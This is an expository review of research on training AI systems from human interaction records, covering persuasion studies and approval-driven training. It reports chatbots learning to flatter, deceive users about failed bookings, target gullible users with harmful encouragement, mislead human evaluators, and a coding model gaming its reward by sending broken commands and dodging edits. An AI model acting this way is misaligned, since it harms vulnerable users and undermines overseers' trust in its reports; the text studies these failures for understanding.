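Their experiments with people covered only the short case. Thirty people online and 13 in person scored higher with opaque robots but showed no clear preference for either kind. In the block-stacking task, participants identified the robot's type 48% of the time when it was opaque, no better than guessing, and 75% of the time when it was transparent. The opaque arm was still easy to work with because it picked the same blocks whatever its type. People couldn't tell what it was able to do, but it behaved consistently, unlike the drone, whose next move was hard to predict.

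Several of the same researchers have since tried to limit the damage to trust. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, report that the unpredictability of earlier methods narrows safety margins and makes people less trusting and less comfortable. Their car tracks a driver's immediate strategy along with a slower belief about whether the car is assertive or defensive. It then minimises

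$$\beta\, C_{\text{infl}} + (1-\beta)\, C_{\text{trust}}$$

where $C_{\text{infl}}$ is high when the driver thinks the car is easy to exploit, $C_{\text{trust}}$ is high when the car behaves erratically, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. In repeated lane merges, the car performed about as well as cars that relied on unpredictability, and people trusted it significantly more.

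## Learning from records of advice and conversation

Much more of a person's thinking stays hidden in advice and conversation than in driving, where beliefs about the car soon show in how the person drives. Someone who accepts an explanation may have understood it or may just want to move on, and a program has to guess which from a questionnaire or the wording of the last reply. Rewards also arrive later than in a cooking game, where players earn points as soon as they serve a soup. The benefit of a lesson appears only when the student next works alone.

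With conversations, the reward is also harder to change after the data is collected. Hong and colleagues could rescore old kitchen games for a new task because the game records contained everything needed to calculate the points. A conversation record includes only the outcomes that somebody measured, so if it ends when the listener agrees to donate, researchers can't later tell from it whether the listener paid.

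### Choosing how to help with a decision

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to decide what kind of help to give. Participants read about a fictional person, such as a 31-year-old cook who wants to lose weight and become more flexible, and chose the better of two sets of exercises. An AI adviser, whose advice the researchers had scripted, was wrong on about a quarter of the questions. For each question, the program had four possible actions:

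- give no help
- explain a relevant fact without recommending an answer
- recommend an answer and explain it
- offer the recommendation and explanation only if the person clicks for them

To collect records, the researchers had 142 people answer 33 questions each. Participants answered nine test questions without help, spread before, between and after two blocks of 12 questions. Each question was about one of four topics, such as safety or the person's goal, and each participant saw three of the topics. Within each block, the researchers randomly picked one type of help for each topic, though they picked "no help" less often than the others.

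The program's state consisted of five facts: the topic, whether the adviser was right, how well the person had done on that topic so far, how well they had done on the first three questions, and their *need for cognition*. Need for cognition is a personality trait that describes how willing someone is to think hard when they don't have to, and it was measured here with four questions. The topic had four possible values and the others had two each, which makes 64 states.

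The reward for each question was

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda\, d$$

where $p$ is 1 if the person answered correctly, and $d$ is 1 if they later answered a test question on the same topic correctly without help. To train for accuracy, Buçinca and colleagues set both $\lambda$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero. The Q-value of a type of help is then just an estimate of how often people in that state answered correctly with it. To train for learning, they set $\lambda$ to 1 and $\gamma$ to 0.99. The same 142 records served both purposes because the researchers had measured both outcomes.

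### Why random assignment helps

Ordinary records of advice can make good help look harmful. Suppose half of all questions are hard and the rest are easy. People working alone get 40% of the hard ones and 80% of the easy ones right, and help adds 10 percentage points in both cases. A sensible adviser helps with 80% of the hard questions but only 20% of the easy ones. In the records, people get 58% of the questions right with help and 72% without it. A program trained on these records, without data on which questions were hard, will learn to withhold help.

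If a coin toss decides who gets help, the figures are 70% with help and 60% without, so the benefit is visible. Random assignment therefore deals with the problem of hidden information in the kitchen records, where a partner might already have been on the way to fetch a plate.

It also gives the program some experience of every option. The 142 people answered 3,408 questions in the two blocks, an average of about 13 for each combination of state and type of help. Buçinca and colleagues could therefore use ordinary Q-learning, without a penalty on untried actions. But an estimate from 13 answers is still rough. If the true accuracy is 70%, it will typically be off by 12 or 13 points.

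### Accuracy improved, but skill mostly did not

In the first test, 316 new people each used the accuracy policy, the learning policy or an adviser that always gave a recommendation with an explanation. The policies were trained separately for people with low and high need for cognition. Both groups answered significantly more questions correctly with the accuracy policy than with the adviser that always gave the same type of help. In the second test, with 964 people, the accuracy policy also outperformed an adviser that gave only explanations and one that chose the type of help at random.

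Some groups did better than the adviser alone. In the first test, people with high need for cognition got 75% of the questions right with the accuracy policy, while the adviser's recommendations were right 71% of the time.

These gains depended on information that a real system would not have, as Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge. The state included whether the adviser's recommendation was right, and the accuracy policy mostly withheld help when the recommendation was wrong. There were only two options, so a program with this information could have replaced every wrong recommendation with the right one. A real system would have to estimate its own uncertainty, and the gain would depend on how good that estimate was.

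The learning policy improved learning in only one comparison. In the first test, people with low need for cognition did better on the final unaided questions after using the learning policy than after using the accuracy policy, but no better than people who had used the fixed adviser. In the second test, neither group learned significantly more with the learning policy than with any other.

There are several likely reasons why skill was harder to improve:

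- **The records said less about it.** Each person provided 24 results for accuracy but only six for learning, since one test question per topic followed each block. Each of those six results had to stand for the effect of help on four questions.
- **No type of help taught reliably.** The explanations gave facts, such as that pilates improves flexibility, but the questions also required people to weigh one need against another.
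- **Some people may not have needed it.** Those with high need for cognition learned about the same amount with every policy, presumably because they were already thinking about the material.
- **The second test left less room to learn.** The researchers added more test questions to measure learning better, but cut the number of questions with help from 21 to 15.

The randomisation method may also have mattered. During data collection, each person got the same type of help for all four questions on a topic within a block. The trained policies could switch the type of help between questions, and the records contained little evidence about what people learn from such mixtures.

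Advice that improves learning does not always improve accuracy. In the second test, people with low need for cognition learned more from an adviser that only explained than from one that also recommended an answer, but they were also more likely to follow it when it was wrong. A company that measured only accuracy during use might drop the adviser that taught people more. The learning results also cover a very short time, because the final questions came at the end of a session that typically lasted about 14 minutes.

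### Why conversations are harder to learn from

Buçinca and colleagues' program chose among four actions, but in a conversation any sentence is a possible action, and almost no two conversations pass through the same state. Researchers often simplify the problem by training one program to choose from a short list of strategies and using another to find or write the words.

A record of a conversation shows only one reply at each point. To address this, Zeng, Legaspi and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Reasoning to Optimize Persuasive Dialogue Policies*, generated other replies that the speaker could have given and predicted the listener's reactions. They used PersuasionForGood, a collection of 1,017 conversations in which one person asks another to donate to a charity. In one conversation, the listener donated 5 cents, and the method predicts that a different reply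 would have raised this to \$1. The improvements reported in the paper are in predicted rewards, not actual donations.

Predicted rewards can be very inaccurate. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) used the same conversations to train a program that estimates the listener's personality after every exchange. Its reward combined predictions of whether the listener would agree to donate, how much they would give and whether they would change their mind. The prediction of agreement explained only about 1.5% of the variation between people, and the prediction of the amount about 16%. The program appeared to do better when it took personality into account, but a language model simulated the listeners and the rewards came from these same predictors, so the result is very weak evidence about whether the program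 would persuade a real person.

This collection at least records what people did after the conversations. Some people who agreed to donate gave nothing, and a program rewarded only for agreement would still be rewarded for those conversations.

### Persuading people to leave a fire

*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) trains a program to act as an emergency operator and persuade residents to evacuate before a wildfire reaches them. The training records came from an earlier simulation in which participants played the operator and experimenters played the residents. At each turn, the program uses the resident's recent messages to pick one of several styles of speaking, and a language model writes a reply in that style. The reward is 1 if the resident finally agrees to leave and 0 otherwise. The training method, a variant of Q-learning, avoids estimating the value of actions that are missing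 from the records.

Two of the study's three tests used language models as residents, and the third used paid people who played residents in a text chat, so nobody faced a real fire. Zhang and colleagues compared DiPS with a language model that had no access to the records, and with one that could look up examples from them but did not choose a style.

| Residents | DiPS | Language model alone | Language model with examples |
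|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 63% | 81% | 78% |
| People playing a role | 79% | 74% | 68% |
| Simulated, after revisions | 92% | 88% | 78% |

DiPS went from worst to best when people replaced the simulated residents, which is a good reason not to rely on simulated listeners alone. But its lead with people was only two conversations. It succeeded in 44 out of 54, and the language model alone succeeded in 42. The percentages don't reflect these counts directly because they give each fictional character equal weight, although some appeared in many more conversations than others. The lead in the final test was also two conversations, 46 against 44 out of 50. Zhang and colleagues had revised both the simulated residents and DiPS after seeing the results with people, so the final test isn't independent confirmation.

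The records were also badly suited to comparing styles. Each style came from conversations with one resident, and training treated those conversations as uses of that style, so a style could look effective because its resident was easy to persuade. If the original operators had used randomly assigned styles with every resident, the program could have separated a style's effect from how easily the resident was persuaded.

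It was also hard to determine who had agreed. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge this in both training and evaluation. In the first test, it matched human annotators on 72% of conversations, and it often marked a conditional "yes" as uncertain when the annotators counted it as a success.

The reward also did not depend on whether the operator's promises were true. In one simulated conversation, DiPS told Ross, a van driver stranded with elderly passengers, that help would arrive within 15 to 20 minutes. The human annotator counted this as a success, and would have done so whether or not any help existed. In real use, a system trained on this reward could learn to make promises nobody could keep.

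When people played Ross, the three automated operators succeeded only half the time. Human operators in the earlier simulation had succeeded 93% of the time, but experimenters played Ross then, so the comparison is loose. In one failed conversation, the language model kept telling Ross to evacuate after hearing that the passengers used walkers and wheelchairs. Ross needed a vehicle, so better wording would not have solved the problem.

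### Training on political conversations

There is far more evidence on political persuasion. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants talked to one of 19 language models, which had instructions to persuade them of one of 707 positions. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average final agreement between these participants and a control group.

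Researchers tried two ways of training on recorded conversations. The first, a form of filtered behaviour cloning, trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The second used 56,283 conversations to train a *reward model*, a separate program that predicts from the conversation so far how much the listener's opinion will change. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted change.

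| Change | Gain in persuasion | Starting from |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | 0.26 points, not significant | 7.3 points |
| Choosing replies with the reward model (open models) | 2.32 points | 7.3 points |
| Choosing replies with the reward model (commercial models) | 0.63 points | 9.8 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 points | 10.6 points |
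| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.43 points | 8.5 points |

As in the kitchen task, using records to predict results worked better than copying the best examples. The prediction works much like a Q-value, but unlike full reinforcement learning, this method only chooses among replies that the language model would have written anyway. This makes it less likely to select replies that the reward model wrongly scores highly, but may also limit the gain. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models benefited less because their candidate replies were too similar.

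With the reward model, a small open model became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This matters for oversight because safeguards built into a large commercial model don't stop someone from training a small one to persuade people.

The paper also reports a larger gap of 3.50 points between two versions of GPT-4o. That gap came from undisclosed changes in OpenAI's own training, so it isn't evidence about learning from persuasive conversations.

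The reward model made the models more persuasive but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Imitation raised that share by 4.89 points but did not make the models significantly more persuasive. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of what they tested would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across the experiments.

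The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive. More persuasive systems made more factual claims, and a larger share of those claims were wrong. The reward model's target was the change in opinion, and nothing in that target discouraged false claims. A designer could add a penalty for them, and if falsehoods are a by-product, the penalty might reduce persuasion only a little, though the paper does not test this.

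### From opinions to actions

Two papers from 2026, with six experiments between them, confirmed that conversations with AI can change people's opinions, and also measured what people did. The researchers gave existing models instructions instead of training them on recorded conversations, so the experiments did not test whether the gain from the reward model replicates.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had language models ask people to sign real petitions. Signing required a name and an email address. Across two studies with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. In the first study, people also gave an average of 8p more to the organisation behind the petition.

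The approach that changed opinions most in the 2025 experiments was again among the best at doing so, but it increased signatures the least of the eight approaches in the second study. Effects on opinion and on signing were uncorrelated across versions of the conversations, though the first study compared only 15 versions and the second only eight, so a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. Still, opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

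Changes in opinion are easy to record in logged conversations, but a system that learns to produce them may not be learning to change what people do. Safety tests that measure only changes in opinion could also miss a risk, since a system that does poorly on them could still be good at getting sympathetic people to act.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. It was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

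The study also tested, in effect, whether people can learn from such records. Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed them their old conversations, how far each had moved the listener, and what the AI would have said instead. Their later conversations were only 1 point more persuasive, a difference that was not statistically significant. The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as their own. This suggests that the AI's lead came mainly from how much it could write in the time available, which people could not learn to match by studying transcripts.

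A signature or a donation is real behaviour, but each is a single, fairly small act by someone paid to take part in a study. The evidence of lasting influence covers only opinions. One month after the first of the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on people's stated beliefs remained, so a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4.

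## What goes wrong when users' approval is the reward

Researchers who study persuasion can ask people how their opinions have changed. A company that runs a chatbot can instead use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give its replies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that these ratings are free, and that training on them could make a chatbot more popular and better suited to each user.

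But a rating depends on the person as well as on the reply. A chatbot can win approval by answering better, or by changing what the person believes, feels or does before they rate the reply. If users give a thumbs-up to false reassurance and a thumbs-down to honest warnings, training makes false reassurance more likely, even if nobody intended that. The recommender that converted Bob gained in the same way, because Bob gave higher ratings after he was converted.

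Approval is *gameable* when a system can win it by harmful means such as flattery or deception. Williams and colleagues distinguish gaming, which exploits the way people already rate replies, from tampering, which changes people more deeply, for example by altering their preferences. Their experiments demonstrate gaming, but even a system that can only game its users has an incentive to learn which ones are easiest to fool.

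### Why people approve of replies that harm them

People like replies that agree with them, though less than many discussions of flattery assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured this in three large collections of human judgements. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where paid workers picked the more helpful of two replies, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models, the figures were 28.4% and 19.8%. The two figures were almost equal in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries.

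Much of the preference for agreeable replies appeared where the user was right. But when Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, they favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points. In the same situation, Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. How much people reward *sycophancy* (agreement or flattery that the facts don't justify) therefore seems to depend on who is rating and what they think they are judging.

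Training can turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a reward model learns to predict which reply people prefer. The chatbot then learns to earn high rewards without moving too far from its original behaviour. In the standard method, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\eta}$$

where $x$ is the user's message, $y$ is a reply, $\pi_0$ is the chatbot before this training, $r$ is the reward, and $\eta$ sets how strongly training holds the chatbot to its original behaviour.

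Leaving out ties, the HH-RLHF workers preferred the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time, which a standard reward model would represent as a reward difference of about 0.35. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies are flattering and differ from the rest only in earning this extra reward. Training raises their share to about 14% with $\eta$ at 1, and to about 79% with $\eta$ at 0.1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a general condition: sycophancy increases when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the high-reward replies that the original model would give.

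People also rate a reply before they know its consequences. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. They looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions, such as those where Claude wrote complete messages for a user to send to a partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The rate was well below average where there were signs that users had already acted against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. But it remained above average where users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they had not noticed that the beliefs were false.

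These ratings come from people who chose to give them, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same users would have rated a different reply. Still, we would expect this pattern if ratings reflected only the harms people had already recognised.

Sometimes people cannot see the results of the work they are rating. Someone who asks an assistant to book a flight may see its message but not the error that the booking tool returned. A false confirmation looks like a true one until the traveller reaches the airport, long after giving the rating.

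### Training a chatbot on simulated ratings

Williams and colleagues tested what a chatbot would learn from users with these weaknesses. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. Language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

In each round, the chatbot held a new batch of conversations. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. This method suits this kind of feedback because it doesn't need people to compare two replies to the same message. The updated chatbot then began the next round.

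| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Feels tempted by something harmful, such as drinking or theft, and likes encouragement | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket or reservation, but cannot see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, ignore the error, or talk the user out of booking |
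| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, and gives higher ratings after trying it | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Political questions | Reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

One simulated user of the therapy chatbot, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and suggested how to keep colleagues from noticing. Before training, the model had behaved almost entirely well outside the action-advice setting. Harmful behaviour still emerged within a few rounds of training, even though new behaviour could come only from random variation in the model's replies.

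The action-advice setting comes closest to changing the user whose approval is the reward, because the user acts on the chatbot's first reply before rating the next one. It is also one of the least realistic settings, because the simulation gives users a good experience whenever they try the harmful action, so the chatbot never encounters a user who regrets it.

### Finding the users who can be fooled

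Williams and colleagues first simulated only users who gave gameable feedback. For the therapy chatbot, they then mixed in users who preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

An example with invented ratings shows why this pays.

| Reply | Rating from an ordinary user | Rating from a gameable user |
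|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 7 | 4 |
| Harmful encouragement | 2 | 9 |

If 2% of users are gameable, giving everyone sound advice earns an average reward of 6.94, and encouraging everyone earns 2.14. Encouraging only the gameable users and giving the rest sound advice earns 7.04. The gain over sound advice for everyone is a tenth of a point on average, but five points in each conversation with a gameable user, which is enough for training to reinforce the behaviour there.

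The chatbot also has to recognise these users. With the ratings above, encouragement raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. When 2% of users are gameable, a clue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else to meet that threshold. The experiment supplied very clear clues, since each conversation came with a profile of the user, and the gameable users' profiles implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

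Williams and colleagues also tried subtler clues. In one version, the profiles differed only in favorite color, red for gameable users and blue for the others, and the chatbot learned to target the users who liked red. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. But half the users in these tests were gameable, so targeting was worthwhile with a much weaker clue than it would require if such users were rare. The study doesn't show that a chatbot could pick out a rare vulnerable user from faint clues, although a commercial chatbot that remembers months of conversation may have stronger ones.

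User profiles can also affect chatbots not trained in this way. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a question along with a profile of the fictional user asking it, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points.

When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. For one man tempted to take methamphetamine, it also reasoned that agreeing with him would keep him coming back. The researchers' instructions pressed the model to keep questioning its motives, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply. Even so, someone trying to catch targeting by checking only whether the stated motive was kind would have missed most of these cases.

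### Remedies that moved the problem

To reduce the harmful behaviour, Williams and colleagues first tried mixing examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. This helped only slightly, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. A likely reason is that a model can behave well on general safety examples and still encourage a gameable user of a therapy chatbot.

They then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that applied written principles and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every case.

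In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter's input included the failed tool call, and its instructions classed hiding an error as deception, but it still missed many of these replies.

Filters can cause this kind of shift because they remove some harmful behaviours more reliably than others. Suppose 100 highly rated conversations consist of 60 with lies, 20 with attempts at discouragement and 20 with honest replies. A filter that catches 95% of the lies and 20% of the discouragement leaves 3, 16 and 20 of these, which raises discouragement from 20% of the training examples to 41%. The experiment may also have made discouragement more likely, because its simulated error messages included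 an instruction not to suggest buying or booking after an error.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline cases that remained.

### Why standard tests missed the harm

Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbots two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxicity. In one sycophancy test, the chatbot answers quiz questions, with or without a hint about which answer the user believes. The other measures whether the chatbot's feedback on poems, arguments and solutions to maths problems is more positive when the user claims to have written them. In the toxicity test, the chatbot completes unfinished sentences.

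The harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original model on these tests. When only 2% of users in training were gameable, there was no difference. None of the tests includes a gullible user who is tempted to gamble, so they never trigger the behaviour. A chatbot can answer questions about capital cities truthfully and still tell that user to buy another lottery ticket. Adding safety data to the training made the harm even harder to detect, because it improved the test scores without reducing the harm much.

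A random sample of real conversations would include some vulnerable users, but an average could still hide what happens to them. If a chatbot harms every one of the 2% of users who are gameable and nobody else, it will appear to behave well in about 980 of 1,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues recommend examining conversations like those used in training. A language model could do some of this work, but it would probably miss the subtler behaviour, as their filters did.

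Their experiments show that training on gameable feedback can produce targeted harm, but not how often it would do so in practice. All the users were simulated, the booking tool always failed, and another language model judged most of the behaviour. The chatbots were small by present standards, though similar behaviour appeared in larger models with up to 27 billion parameters. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training over as many as ten turns was too unstable to increase the harm significantly, so the study provides little evidence about persuasion that builds up over time.

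### Testing human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training a model on approval affects people's judgement of its output. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer and 10 programming students ten minutes to judge each program.

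For question answering, the reward came from a model that predicted human judgements. For programming, it came from passing the two simplest tests of each program, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
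| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. When answering questions, they learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the students' own tests.

Two years later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported serious problems with the training. Carroll was also a lead author of the experiments with simulated users. The training code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the model being trained usually had to guess. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could judge only how plausible the model's argument sounded.

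Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three setups, with a newer model, full stories and other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it stayed at about 50%. When they restored the missing-information problem but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the reward no longer rose in ways that reduced accuracy. They did not repeat the tests with people.

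In a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues reply that many developers have to shorten texts and that real evaluators lack the time to check long documents. Both points are reasonable, but a company would normally try to avoid training a model on questions it cannot answer. The question-answering results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but they do show that arguments tuned to sound plausible can fool people who have three minutes to consult the story.

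The programming results are more reliable. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also agree that training on users' approval gives AI systems an incentive to mislead them, and say this has already happened in commercial systems.

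### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded on Sunday 27 April by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says that user ratings can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It had also seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had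 no evidence of a broad effect.

The update did well in OpenAI's routine tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The users' approval was weak evidence of quality because trials of this kind count thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to get.

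This was OpenAI's early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help when people come to regret following a chatbot's advice, but not when, like Bob, they approve of how it changed them.

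### Training on real users in 2026

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, trains its Composer model on the responses of people using it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, say that it can release a new version every five hours. They report two ways in which the model learned to avoid bad rewards:

- Composer sends commands to other programs, such as a request to read a file. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to send broken ones on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.
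- Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made to users' code. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (2026) points out that the second habit would have made the model seem cautious and annoying to users. In a trial with users, the training increased the share of edits that stayed in people's code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

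Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work on real users, because real users are trying to get something done. This is plausible for programming, where people can run the code and delete it if it fails, but less so for personal advice, given that Claude users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings.

Replacing user ratings with a broader reward does not necessarily solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues took a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies and tested it on 360 prompts designed to invite harmful influence. It sometimes scored the more harmful reply higher. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using automated judges. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the judges' instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness than when they played those values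 down. The researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to have this effect.

The most encouraging result comes from training on the kind of conversation where sycophancy occurs. Anthropic studied conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic then added training data on guidance for its next models. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it improved in other areas too.

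Williams and colleagues had much less success with safety data, perhaps because theirs came from general datasets. Their chatbot was also earning rewards from gameable users while it trained on the safety examples. Anthropic's result shows that targeted data can reduce sycophancy, but it doesn't show that such data would still work if the same model were also learning to win thumbs-ups.

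## Measuring how much a system influences people

Anthropic could read its models' replies and count how often they flattered people. Measuring how much such replies change what people believe or do is harder, because it requires a comparison with people who used a different system or none. A developer can gather this evidence in stages, and the early stages put nobody at risk.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
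|---|---|---|
| State the comparison | What "influence" will mean in the results | How large the influence is |
| Estimate effects from records | Roughly what a similar policy would have done | The effect of actions the old policy rarely or never took |
| Test with simulated users | How often the system tries to manipulate | Whether real people would change |
| Run a controlled study with people | The average effect, compared with a chosen alternative | Rare harms, and effects that build up over months |
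| Monitor use | Which problems occur, and in what kinds of conversation | What would have happened without the system |

### Stating the comparison

Suppose that 30% of people exercise on a given evening with no app, 40% do with an ordinary phone reminder, and 42% do with an AI trainer like Diana's. The trainer's influence is 12 percentage points compared with no app, but only 2 compared with a reminder. Someone asking whether the app changes how often people exercise needs the first figure, while a company deciding whether to pay for the AI needs the second.

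The developer also has to choose what to measure and when. The outcome could be whether Diana says she intends to exercise, whether she exercises tonight, or whether she is still exercising in March. Choosing in advance stops the developer from reporting whichever outcome happened to change. Propensity and efficacy need separate measures because propensity roughly corresponds to process harm and efficacy to outcome harm.

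### Reweighting old records

Suppose the trainer currently nudges people on a random 20% of evenings, and the company is considering a policy of nudging them on 80%. The company can estimate the new policy's effect from its existing records by giving more weight to the kind of evening that would become more common. Each evening's weight is the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. An evening with a nudge gets a weight of $0.8/0.2 = 4$, and an evening without one gets a weight of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$.

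Say that people exercised on 100 of 200 evenings with a nudge and 240 of 800 without. The estimate for the new policy is

$$\frac{4 \times 100 + 0.25 \times 240}{1000} = 0.46$$

compared with 0.34 in the record. This is reliable for one evening at a time, but nudges may wear off or build into a habit, so the company needs to know what happens after many of them. For a sequence of $T$ steps, the weights multiply:

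$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Ten nudges in a row therefore get a weight of $4^{10}$, or about one million. The old policy would produce such a run about once in ten million attempts, and the new one about one time in nine. A record of 100,000 people would probably contain no such run, so the estimate would leave out a sequence that is common under the new policy. If one person did have such a run, that person would outweigh everyone else.

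A common way to estimate how much information remains is to divide the number of records by the average squared weight. That average is 3.25 for one evening and about 131,000 for ten, so a million ten-evening records would give about as much information as eight collected under the new policy. Capping the largest weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it towards the old policy's results.

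Reweighting also requires knowing how likely the old policy was to take each action, and it can't estimate the effect of an action that policy never took. If the old policy relied on information missing from the record, the estimate will be biased, for the same reason that help looked harmful when advisers gave it mostly on hard questions.

### Predicting changes in preference

A company can instead fit a model of its users to the records and simulate how they would respond to a new policy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses this method to predict, before a recommender is deployed, how it would change its users' preferences.

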